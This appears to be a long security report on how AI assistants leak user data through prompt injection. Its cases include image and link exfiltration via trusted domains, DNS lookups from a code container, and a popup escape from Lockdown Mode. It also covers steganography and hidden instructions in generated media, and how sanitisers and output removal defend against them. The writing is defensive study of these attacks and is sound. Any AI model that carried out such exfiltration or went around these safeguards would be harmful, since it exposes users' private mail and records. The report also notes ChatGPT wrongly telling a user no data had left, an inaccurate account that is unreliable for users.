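According to Legit Security, GitHub chose the simpler fix of turning off images in Copilot Chat completely, and the flaw was closed as of 14 August 2025. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix more narrowly, as stopping people from using Camo to leak sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate, since turning off images would have that effect. Neither account mentions anyone exploiting the flaw outside Mayraz's tests.

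### No images at all

Once a chat window stops loading images, an attacker gains nothing from finding a trusted domain that forwards requests or from collecting signed addresses. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images does not apply to it. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which a later section covers, restricts more than images.

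Gemini uses software that finds outside images in a reply and blocks them. In principle, such software could miss an unusual form of image, as Copilot's redaction did. A chat window with no code for displaying outside images avoids this risk because it doesn't need to detect them.

Links can leak data even when images are turned off. Before he found a way around Camo, Mayraz had Copilot put private data into a link and relied on the user to click it. Google uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying harmful sites, to help check links for signs of danger. This probably stops many known scams, but an attacker's new site may not have a bad record yet.

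A warning before a link opens gives the user a chance to notice an odd address, but it won't help much if the user expected a link and trusts the assistant. A company that handles very sensitive data could go further and allow links only to its own sites, or show addresses as plain text. Users would then have to copy an address to visit a source. That may be acceptable for a mailbox assistant, but it would make a search assistant impractical.

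### Trusted domains that forward requests

In both EchoLeak and CamoLeak, the browser contacted only domains on the allowlist, and a trusted server then contacted the attacker's. If even one permitted domain will fetch any address it receives, the allowlist in effect permits requests to any site on the web.

Developers should therefore check, for each domain on the list, whether any service there fetches addresses that strangers supply. This can be hard for an entry that covers everything under teams.microsoft.com, because a large company may run many services there and can add another at any time. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the application's own sites and avoiding entries that cover a whole group of addresses.

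Microsoft had the same problem again with a flaw disclosed in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (CVE-2026-42824). The victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link that contained instructions for Copilot's search feature. Copilot searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users give it, so it forwarded the data to the attacker's server. Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia had published a year earlier.

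Another Microsoft safeguard made the browser show any HTML in a reply as plain text. But Copilot streamed its replies and applied this safeguard only once a reply was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. Varonis recommends making output safe when the browser displays it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* states that Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its servers and that there were no reports of attackers using it.

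In two leaks disclosed in August 2026, the assistant itself opened a web address containing the user's data. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes one in xAI's Grok that still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after Adversa reported it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the other, which Microsoft patched on 18 August, and identifies the affected product as Copilot Personal, the consumer version, although SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) calls it Microsoft 365 Copilot. Neither blocking images nor a content security policy would have stopped these leaks, because the user's browser did not make the request.

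### How much a disclosed leak can show

One working demonstration proves that a defence failed, but it doesn't show how often the defence fails. Researchers mostly publish attacks that worked. GitHub rewards prompt injection reports only if they demonstrate a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another project. Someone who tries to attack Copilot and fails has nothing to submit, so the public record includes successful attacks but not the number of attempts.

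Vulnerability catalogues also leave out some leaks that companies don't regard as flaws. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated a no-click leak in Copilot Chat and says that Microsoft did not commit to fixing it because Microsoft didn't consider it a vulnerability. Willison quotes a researcher who reported an image leak in Antigravity and was told that the behaviour was intended.

Knowing the failure rate of a probabilistic defence would be very useful. A tester can send a classifier thousands of rewordings of a malicious email and count how many get through. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tools the company has built to measure its exposure to prompt injection.

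An allowlist with a hole in it fails consistently. The Teams address would presumably have forwarded every request until Microsoft closed it, so a percentage failure rate would mean little. The number of such holes and how long they stay open would be more useful to know. Nobody outside these companies can count the holes, and the companies may not know the number either.

The disclosures show the minimum time that some of these flaws stayed open. GitHub took about three and a half months to confirm a fix for the 2024 Copilot Chat leak and about two months to fix CamoLeak. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about eight to fix CoSnitch. These periods start when a researcher reported the flaw, and an attacker could have found it earlier.

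## Payloads inside image, audio and video files

A chat window that loads no outside images can still show pictures that the assistant makes itself, such as a chart of the budget. The file can carry a payload in any of three places:

- the file's format, as when an SVG drawing contains a script
- the pixel or sound values, where tiny changes can hold hidden data
- signals for another machine, such as an instruction that a vision model (a model that takes images as input) reads and follows

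A defence can clear one of these places without clearing the others. For example, saving the chart in a new file removes any script but may copy every bit hidden in the pixels.

### Generated pictures and files written by code

An image generator produces colour values. The provider's software then encodes them as a PNG or JPEG file and writes the rest of the file, including the header and metadata (such as the picture's date and author). A compromised generator could therefore hide data in the picture, but it would normally have nowhere to put a script.

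Many assistants also make files by writing a program and running it. The program can write any bytes, so it can produce a picture with a second file inside it or a message in a comment field. An outsider who gets instructions into the assistant's prompt could ask for such a file in place of an ordinary chart. SVG drawings carry a similar risk even if no program runs, because the model writes them directly as text.

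The provider can remove most of this difference by decoding every picture that the assistant's code produces and encoding it again with trusted software.

### Scripts in SVG drawings

ChatGPT had a flaw of this kind until at least 30 March 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), it displayed SVG drawings inline, so a drawing's text became part of the chat page. In most modern browsers, the drawing could then add its own HTML to the page. In its *CVE-2025-43714* (2025) entry, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

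MITRE mentions showing the SVG as text in a code block as a safe alternative. This is a form of escaping, and a user who asked for a logo sees its code instead of the image. A server can instead render the SVG and send the browser only the pixels. The user then sees the logo and the browser receives nothing it could run, but a designer can't edit the shapes.

### Metadata and files with two formats

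Metadata fields can hold a lot of free text that isn't visible in the picture. They are easy to delete, but this also removes useful information, such as the photographer's name or a label saying that AI made the picture.

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. One program may open it as a photograph while another runs it as a script. A simple file type check can't stop this, because the file is a valid photograph. The check still catches a program that somebody has just renamed as a picture.

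Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched published reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attack chains that used polyglots. They also cite an earlier test in which four commercial malware detectors missed all 199 malicious files that combined a JPEG picture with a Java program. The detectors probably identified each file as a picture and never checked it for a program.

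Koch and colleagues built a generator that imitates the polyglots in those attacks, then trained a neural network on the files it produced. The network reached an F1 score of 99.20% at telling polyglots from ordinary files, compared with 93.32% for the best existing tool. YARA rules written for images detected only 82.08% of the polyglots. The researchers acknowledge that the network's score may not hold for format combinations absent from its training data.

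For images, Koch and colleagues recommend content disarm and reconstruction, which rebuilds a file from its visible content and discards the rest. Their tool, ImSan, loads the picture with the Pillow image library and writes the pixels to a new file without metadata. They ran it on 392 image polyglots, inspected the results by hand, and found that it had disarmed all of them.

Rebuilding the file is more reliable than detection because the tool never has to recognise the second file. But the library has to read the suspect file before rebuilding it, and a flaw in the library could let an attacker take over the tool. Koch and colleagues note two vulnerabilities reported in Pillow in 2022 and advise running the tool in isolation. ImSan also handles only formats that Pillow can read and write, which excludes SVG. Koch and colleagues did not test ways to bypass rebuilding.

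In a 2021 attack described in their survey and linked to the North Korean group Lazarus, the attackers' software converted a PNG picture to BMP, an older format that usually stores colour values uncompressed. The conversion decompressed the contents, and the resulting file also worked as a script. A sanitiser that rebuilt pictures as BMP files might produce such a script in the same way. JPEG is a safer output format because it compresses the colour values and changes them.

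### Data hidden in pixels

A compromised assistant could hide part of the mailbox in the budget chart, and a thief could extract the data once the company publishes the chart. Programs can also extract hidden data. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions malware that collected meme images from Twitter and extracted commands from them.

Most pictures store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Changing one of these numbers by 1 makes no visible difference, so the last binary digit of each can hold one bit of a message. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels then has room for

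1,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3,000,000 bits

That is 375,000 bytes, or about 60,000 words of English. About half of the digits will already have the right value by chance, so hiding the message changes only about half of the colour values.

Researchers measure how close an altered picture is to the original by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If *E* is the average squared change in a colour value, then

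PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / *E*)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The hidden message above changes half of the values by 1, so *E* is 0.5 and the PSNR is about 51 decibels.

Rebuilding the picture as a PNG keeps the whole message, because PNG preserves every colour value. JPEG describes each small block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the amounts, which slightly changes the colour values. Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, measured a PSNR of 43.4 decibels after JPEG compression at quality 90. That corresponds to a typical change of about 1.7 in each colour value. Few people would notice the change, but it makes the last bit of each value nearly random, so about half of the message's 3 million bits would be wrong, no better than guessing.

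Someone who expects an image to be recompressed can spread each bit over many pixels, but the image then holds much less hidden data. Invisible watermarks, hidden marks that identify where a picture came from, usually work this way. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 of them, and the largest held 1,024 bits. That is about 1/2,900 of the 3 million bits, but it is enough for a password or an encryption key.

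### Finding hidden data

Hiding data in an image slightly disturbs the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and statistical detectors look for that disturbance. Sun and colleagues tested eight detectors on 12 hiding methods, seven that hide one picture inside another and five that hide text. They used 7,200 images from ALASKA#2, a collection made for this kind of test, and a smaller set of high-quality photographs called DIV2K.

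The best detectors were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same hiding method and the same image collection. On the ALASKA#2 collection, a neural network called SiaStegNet had an average F1 score of 0.997 for hidden pictures and 0.969 for hidden text, and took about 1.4 milliseconds per image. It easily detected even hiding methods that left no visible trace.

The detector StegNet performed far worse when the image set or hiding method changed. It scored 0.99 on one hiding method in ALASKA#2 images but 0.03 on the same method in DIV2K images. Half of the test images contained hidden data, so a score of 0.03 means it found at most about 3% of those images. After training on another method, it scored 0.98 on that method and 0.06 on one it was not trained on.

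*Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) also reports that leading detectors did no better than guessing on unfamiliar data. The paper's own detector reached at least 76.55% accuracy across hiding methods of different designs. That is a real improvement, but a service that used it to decide which pictures to withhold would make far too many mistakes.

Detection accuracy can differ widely even for the same hiding method. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports detecting DeepMIH with 99.92% accuracy using a standard set of hand-designed statistics. Sun and colleagues used statistics from the same family with a different classifier and got 52.0%. A published detection rate therefore depends as much on the detector's training as on how well the data is hidden.

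The same caution applies to claims that a hiding method is undetectable. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes a method that hides data in stylised pictures, which the detector SiaStegNet recognised with only 51.00% accuracy. But most of the rival methods in that test were also detected only "higher than 60%" of the time. In the ALASKA#2 test, SiaStegNet scored 98% or better on every picture-hiding method, so it may have had less training in the *Style as Cover* test.

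In tests of another method, *StegGNN* (2026), a detector needed at least 100 matched pairs of images, with and without hidden data, to exceed 95% accuracy. A provider can make plenty of clean images with its own generator, but it can't make the matching images with hidden data unless it knows how the attacker hides it. An attacker can also make detection harder by hiding less data.

Hidden data, like malicious code, is rare, so most alarms are false. If one picture in 10,000 contained hidden data, a detector that was right 99.6% of the time would wrongly flag about 40 pictures for each one it correctly flagged.

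### Destroying hidden data without finding it

Sanitising every picture avoids the need for a detector. Common methods include recompressing, resizing, blurring and adding noise. A stronger method is regeneration, in which a neural network redraws the picture. An autoencoder reduces the picture to a compact summary and rebuilds it from that, so details missing from the summary disappear. A diffusion model adds noise and then removes it, replacing some of the fine detail with its own.

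Ordinary processing can be very effective against methods not designed to withstand it. Sun and colleagues tested five methods of hiding text in images. On DIV2K images, three of them recovered 74% to 92% of messages exactly before processing, but none recovered any after the images were shrunk to 75% of their size and enlarged again. JPEG compression had the same effect, though Sun and colleagues give the quality setting as 95 when describing the test and 75 when reporting the results.

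However, exact recovery is a poor measure of safety. With the best method, CLPSTNet, 84.8% of the bits were still correct after resizing. If the errors were random, suitable error correction could in theory deliver more than a third of the data. JPEG compression damaged the same messages much more.

Frants and Agaian tested sanitisation against Pulsar, which hides error-corrected data in a picture while a diffusion model generates it. They made 64 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 8,192 hidden bytes, or about one bit per pixel. Their own sanitiser adds a little noise, makes a small change calculated to disrupt a diffusion model's attempt to restore the picture, and then removes the noise in one step. One version changes the three colours of each pixel together, which reduces coloured speckle.

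| Treatment | Messages lost | Bits wrong, on average | PSNR (decibels) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.8% | no change | 0.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.5% | 43.4 | 1.8 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 | 1.7 |
| Shrink to 224 pixels and enlarge | 59.4% | 48.2% | 36.3 | 2.0 |
| Mild blur | 12.5% | 47.1% | 38.4 | 2.1 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.0% | 30.4 | 2.1 |
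| Diffusion, one step | 7.8% | 47.0% | 50.5 | 27.7 |
| Frants and Agaian, basic version | 100% | 49.5% | 43.8 | 82.8 |
| Frants and Agaian, colour version | 98.4% | 48.6% | 46.3 | 82.9 |

The new sanitiser destroyed slightly more of the hidden data than JPEG at quality 90 and kept the picture closer to the original. The difference is smaller than it looks in the "messages lost" column, because Frants and Agaian counted a message as lost only if more than 48% of its bits were wrong, the point at which Pulsar's error correction failed. One-step diffusion and the colour version differ by less than two percentage points in wrong bits, but they fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

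Pulsar was also unreliable in this test, with 28.8% of bits wrong before any treatment. The sanitiser used the same diffusion model that had made the pictures, an advantage a defender would seldom have against a stranger. Frants and Agaian did not test other hiding methods or attackers who adapted to the sanitiser.

For most services, JPEG compression is probably the better starting point. It takes about 2 milliseconds and needs no graphics processor, and at quality 70 it destroyed every message in the test. It suits photographs better than charts, where strong compression can blur small lettering.

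### Hidden messages built to survive

An attacker who can send a picture through a sanitiser and look at the result can train a hiding method to withstand it. Sun and colleagues did this with Facebook's image processing. They compared uploaded and downloaded pictures to estimate the compression settings, then retrained DeepMIH, which hides pictures inside other pictures, with simulated compression. Retraining reduced the average error in the recovered secret picture from 73 steps per colour value to 16.

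An error of 16 leaves a picture recognisable but would ruin a program, which needs every bit. Sun and colleagues suggest varying the compression at random so that an attacker can't train for one setting. They also recovered the secrets from test pictures uploaded to X and Instagram, though they tried only ten on each platform.

Tests of watermarks show more broadly what hidden data can survive, because watermarks are designed with compression and cropping in mind. Abud and colleagues ran 34 removal methods against the 32 watermarks, on 1,000 images from each of two collections. Many modern watermarks withstood moderate JPEG compression, blurring and small crops. Rotating the images by 30 degrees defeated many of them, but few users would want charts rotated that way.

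Regeneration damaged watermarks the most. Redrawing a picture with FLUX, an image generator, erased nearly all trace of most watermarks added to finished pictures. The share of wrong bits approached 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

Watermarks also survived better in larger images. JPEG compression at quality 50 corrupted an average of 20% of watermark bits in images of 299 by 299 pixels, but only 7% at about 2,040 by 1,300 pixels. The watermark readers shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out much of the damage. The error rate from regeneration fell less, from 37% to 31%. A sanitiser that works on small test images may therefore do worse on the large pictures people share.

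Some watermarks built into the generation process survived even regeneration. Gaussian Shading, one of the strongest, places 256 bits in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the message affects the whole composition, not just the fine detail. A provider can guard against this by generating the noise with separate, trusted software, so that someone who had tampered only with the model could not control the noise.

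Regenerating a picture to remove a thief's hidden message can also erase the watermark that the provider uses to mark the picture as AI-made. The provider can avoid this by adding its watermark after sanitising the picture.

Changing an image's fine detail cannot remove a message in the visible scene. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) encodes two bits by placing an orange box at the top, right, bottom or left of a picture. The box stays in place when a diffusion model redraws the picture. The study trained a model to remove the box and disrupt the message, and afterwards a classifier never identified the box's original position.

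Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so each answer from a classifier that is always wrong still rules out one position. The sanitiser also had information identifying the object that carried the message. In a budget chart, the order of the bars or the choice of colours could carry the message, and a sanitiser that changed every such feature would no longer preserve the chart.

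### Audio and video

The same defences apply to sound, with sample values in place of colour values. A minute of speech sampled 24,000 times a second has 1.44 million samples, so hiding one bit in each would store 180,000 bytes. Lossy formats such as MP3 and Opus save space by discarding detail that people can hardly hear, and data hidden in that detail affects the sound least. Re-encoding a recording in one of these formats should therefore destroy the simplest hidden messages, as JPEG does for pictures.

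A video file can contain pictures, several soundtracks, subtitles, attachments and metadata. Rebuilding one means decoding the pictures and sound, encoding them again and dropping everything else. Subtitles that the user needs can go through the same checks as any other text.

A video can hold far more hidden data than a still image, even when the data is designed to survive compression. If a 256-bit watermark could change in every frame and still be readable after compression, video at 30 frames a second would carry 7,680 bits a second, or about 58,000 bytes a minute.

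The image experiments are weak evidence of how well sanitisers would handle payloads in audio and video. Four of the watermarks that Abud and colleagues tested were also designed for video, but the tests used still images. Frants and Agaian leave audio and video to future work. An attacker can also repeat a message across many video frames, so damage that would destroy it in one image may not be enough to remove it from a video.

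### Instructions for vision models and voice assistants

A picture that is harmless to a person can still carry a payload for an AI system, such as a prompt injection. The assistant might put a sentence in small, pale lettering at the bottom of the budget chart, and a colleague's assistant might later read it as an instruction.

Sanitisation does little to remove legible text, because it is meant to preserve what the picture shows. A developer can instead run text-recognition software on the finished picture and check the words like any other part of the reply. The check should use the picture at the size the next model will receive, since resizing can change what is legible. It will still miss instructions that the model can interpret but the software can't read.

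Other instructions are invisible. Sun and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers encoded harmful requests in innocuous-looking images, with error correction, and got language models to recover and follow them. Because this payload is hidden data, recompressing or regenerating the image may break it, subject to the limits described earlier.

Voice assistants have a similar weakness, because they can pick up commands that people don't notice. An attacker can hide a command in frequencies above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20,000 hertz. A provider can keep these frequencies out of an audio file by limiting its sampling rate, because a recording can contain frequencies only up to half that rate. Speech sampled 24,000 times a second, for example, contains nothing above 12,000 hertz.

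That limit does not stop a command disguised as noise or music at ordinary frequencies. Compression and added noise may disrupt the command, unless the attacker designed it to survive them. If the assistant reads out a written reply, the provider can also run the recording through several speech recognisers and compare their transcripts with the text. Any extra words would be a reason to withhold the recording.

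None of these checks can cover every machine that might process the output. Limiting what the receiving system can do without a person's approval is safer, as it is with pseudocode that reaches an agent.

### How OpenAI checked GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, can generate speech directly instead of writing a reply for separate software to read out. This makes conversation fast, with an average response time of 320 milliseconds. It also lets the model control the voice, tone and any other sound in the reply. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two main checks on the output, one for the words and one for the voice.

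To check the words, software transcribed the user's speech and the model's reply, and OpenAI's existing text classifier screened both transcripts. It blocked the reply when it detected certain high-severity categories of content. For erotic and violent speech, the system card describes checking only the transcript of the user's request.

OpenAI also converted its written safety tests to speech and scored transcripts of the replies. The model avoided unsafe content in 93% of the spoken tests and 95% of the written ones. Judging by the transcripts, its training to refuse in writing had largely carried over to speech.

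OpenAI acknowledges that a transcript leaves out sound effects, background noise and the identity of the voice. A transcript would also miss data hidden in the sound, and probably a command disguised as noise. It omits tone as well, which could matter because OpenAI's outside testers worried that false information might be more persuasive when the model spoke it with emotion or emphasis.

The voice itself was a particular concern because a model that can imitate anyone could help with fraud. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI allowed only an allowlist of preset voices, which it had created with voice actors, and trained the model to use them. A separate classifier compared the audio with the chosen voice as it streamed and cut off the reply if they did not match.

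In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, meaning about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. The share of false alarms would be higher in everyday use, where such departures are rare. OpenAI reported that non-English conversations were cut off more often than necessary.

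The classifier has an easier task than a detector of malicious code, because it only has to compare the speech with one known voice. The transcript check covers only the words. Another filter blocked outputs that contained music. For the limited first release of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing.

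## Removing a kind of output altogether

OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to sing and used a filter to detect songs, but the model might not follow the instructions and the filter might miss a song. A chatbot that can only output text cannot sing, regardless of the prompt.

A detector checks each reply separately, so an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. Modality removal avoids this problem because a developer, an administrator or the user switches off the whole kind of output before the reply exists, and nothing in the reply can turn it back on.

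In 2023, Bing Chat and ChatGPT could both leak data because they would load an image from any address in a reply. Microsoft used a content security policy to stop images from loading in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI kept outside images but had the app check with a server whether each one was safe to display. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this fix "a bit weird".

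OpenAI has since made its check stricter. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler would not normally have seen an address with a user's budget total written into it, so ChatGPT would look for another source or warn the user. This check is much harder to fool than a classifier, but it still has to inspect every address. In principle, an attacker could publish a set of addresses in advance and have the assistant spell out data by choosing among them, as in CamoLeak. An app that loads no images doesn't need to check image addresses at all.

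Gemini's software for finding and blocking external images also has to inspect every reply, so it counts as a detector with a simple rule rather than a way of removing images altogether.

The case for removing a kind of output is strongest when malicious content is hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that reads like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and states that the assistant has full authorisation. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. It compares the assistant to a customer service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can issue, because customers will sometimes fool them. Removing a kind of output is a stricter limit, since the assistant can't deliver that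 output even when it is fooled.

### At the model, the server or the app

A developer can remove a kind of output by using a model that cannot produce it. A text-only model cannot generate pixels or sound, whatever the prompt. But it can still write an SVG drawing or the address of an image, because both are text.

Code is much harder to remove than images, audio or video because it is text. A model writes a Python program and a recipe with the same vocabulary of tokens, so a developer can't leave out code the way they can leave out an image generator. Training a model to avoid code only makes code less likely. In practice, a developer can either block code with a detector, which will make some errors, or remove whatever would run the code and leave the text on the screen. Like escaping, the second option doesn't stop a user from getting the model to write malware.

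A provider can remove a kind of output at the server by no longer offering the model the tool that produces it, or by ignoring the model's calls to that tool. This single change covers the website and every app, and users cannot undo it by altering the software on their own machines. But the server has little control over what a browser does with text once it arrives.

Removal in the app fills that gap, because the app decides whether to draw a picture or run a script. But every app needs the same change, and ChatGPT's mobile apps kept leaking data after OpenAI added its image check elsewhere. Removal in the app also works only if the user cooperates, since anyone who wants the removed content can often copy it from the raw reply.

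ChatGPT has run code both in the user's browser and on OpenAI's servers. Willison tested a button for running Python in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window for documents and code. The program ran in his browser and, after a warning, could contact outside sites. The older Code Interpreter ran Python on the servers with network access blocked. Blocking the network for one would not have affected the other.

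A developer can go further and let the assistant answer only yes or no, though even those answers let some information through.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

The best-known product that removes whole kinds of output is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations, including companies, universities and healthcare providers. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. The announcement says the mode is for a small set of highly security-conscious people, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users".

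OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gives the restrictions and exceptions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images in ordinary replies | may not appear; ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | off |
| Canvas code | the user cannot approve network access |
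| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse |
| Image generation | still available |
| Uploaded images and files | still available |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | unchanged |

The list restricts some images and permits others, which makes sense if the aim is to limit network requests. Showing an image from the web sends a request to an outside server, while showing a generated one does not. An uploaded file may contain a prompt injection, but uploading it sends nothing to the person who planted the injection. Reading a stored web page is also safe because it sends no live request outside OpenAI's network.

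In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI describes the reasoning in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link. An attack needs both, and Lockdown Mode removes sinks while leaving most sources in place. A stranger's email can still mislead the assistant, but the stranger has fewer ways to get the mailbox's contents out.

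According to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, a web preview in Canvas normally needs the user's approval before it contacts a third party that OpenAI doesn't know. Lockdown Mode removes the option to approve. One reason to remove it is that, as OpenAI observes, frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking. An attacker who controls the page can also give the user a plausible reason to agree.

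The exception for Codex is harder to defend on these grounds, since Codex can handle private source code and its network access is a sink. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain the exception. A likely reason is that programming often requires downloading libraries and reading documentation, and Codex has its own internet setting, with a list of permitted domains and a risk warning. Still, Lockdown Mode doesn't cover all of a user's work with OpenAI's products, as someone who turns it on might assume it does.

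ChatGPT's memory is another weak point, because Rehberger showed earlier that a web page could plant lasting instructions in it. Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, and a user can turn the mode off for a single chat. An instruction planted while the mode was on might therefore do nothing until the user opened a chat with the mode off, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Organisations also have to decide which connected apps to allow, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable all of them in managed workspaces. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps at all, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. For example, an assistant that can comment on a public project page could put a secret in the comment. Reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, but it gives the assistant more private data that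 could leak by another route.

OpenAI warns that, even with Lockdown Mode, a risk of data escaping may remain through "enabled Apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques", and that injected instructions can still make an answer wrong. If the stranger's email persuades the assistant to report a false budget total, Lockdown Mode will not help, because the harm happens on the user's own screen.

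### Willison's case for fixed rules

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode when it reached personal accounts. He listed three conditions for data theft and considered the last, a way to send data out, by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. He especially liked that the restrictions are deterministic and that no AI system evaluates them, because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert an AI judge as well as the assistant it judges.

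Switching off a kind of output seems safer than relying on an AI judge for any route that the rules cover. The judge reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker may find wording that gets it to allow the output, while a switch doesn't read the text at all. This advantage is weaker for a route that nobody has thought of, because a fixed rule does nothing there and a judge might flag something unusual.

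Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data, since there would otherwise be little reason to offer a stricter mode. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its announcement, where it writes that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. Still, OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to cooperate, and that the address check is there for the rest. These default defences may be good enough for someone planning a holiday but too weak for someone whose mailbox a skilled attacker would spend months trying to read.

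### A way out of the code container

The first test of OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026 concerned the feature that analyses data by running Python on OpenAI's servers. The code runs in a container, a closed environment that OpenAI had said could not send requests directly to the internet. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026), a report by the security company Check Point's research arm, Check Point Research, showed that data could still get out. The container blocked ordinary connections but let programs look up domain names, which routinely involves outside servers, and the researchers used those lookups to carry data.

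The researchers demonstrated the leak with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results and described symptoms. The patient's name and the model's medical assessment then reached the researchers' server, with no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

Check Point Research explains that ChatGPT assumed the container couldn't send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer it should resist. Nothing suggests that the model was concealing the leak. The case weakens the hope that an AI judge will catch what the fixed rules miss, because here the model had relied on the rule.

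OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no indication that anyone had exploited it. The March report doesn't mention Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI had announced a week before the fix, so it is not evidence that the mode failed. It does show how a block on network access can be incomplete, and such blocks usually leave some access open. In January 2026, Willison found that the same kind of container still couldn't make outbound requests but could install software packages through a proxy and receive files that ChatGPT had downloaded from the web. These exceptions are useful, but each needs its own safeguards.

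### The preview that could open windows

The second flaw did get past Lockdown Mode. In February 2026, ChatGPT gained a preview for code blocks, which shows HTML as a working web page inside the chat. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* lists React components, SVG images and charts among the other formats ChatGPT may preview. An attacker might influence any of this code, so OpenAI ran previews in a sandbox and had the app ask the user before a preview loaded anything from outside.

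Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, summarises research by Check Point's Alexey Bukhteyev on a flaw in how the sandbox handled pop-up windows. ChatGPT had replaced the browser's function for opening a window with a version that requested approval, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups to open outside it. Bukhteyev found a way for a preview to reach the original function and open a window free of the preview's restrictions, including those of Lockdown Mode.

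The consequences were worst in an older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, which opened such windows without a click. A malicious custom GPT could send the whole conversation to an attacker while the user chatted with it. In a web browser, the user first had to click inside the preview, according to *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026). The window could also pass for part of ChatGPT, since the attacker chose its title and contents. The researchers used it to display a fake update that delivered malware.

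OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing both pop-up permissions from the preview's outer frame, so previews can no longer open windows at all. The original design let them open windows and tried to intercept each attempt. Check Point retested the technique, found it no longer worked, and published its findings on 5 November. Duggan found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but notes that Check Point doesn't say how long the flaw had existed.

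A separate flaw in the same preview feature let an attacker's code run inside the account of a user who opened a shared conversation. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed it on 26 October.

### What a list of disabled features can guarantee

The two Check Point findings showed OpenAI failing to keep the same promise in different ways. One was a gap in OpenAI's block on network access in the container. The other involved HTML previews, which Brinsa points out were missing from Lockdown Mode's published restrictions, although OpenAI introduced the previews and the mode in the same month. The help page's list still doesn't mention HTML previews.

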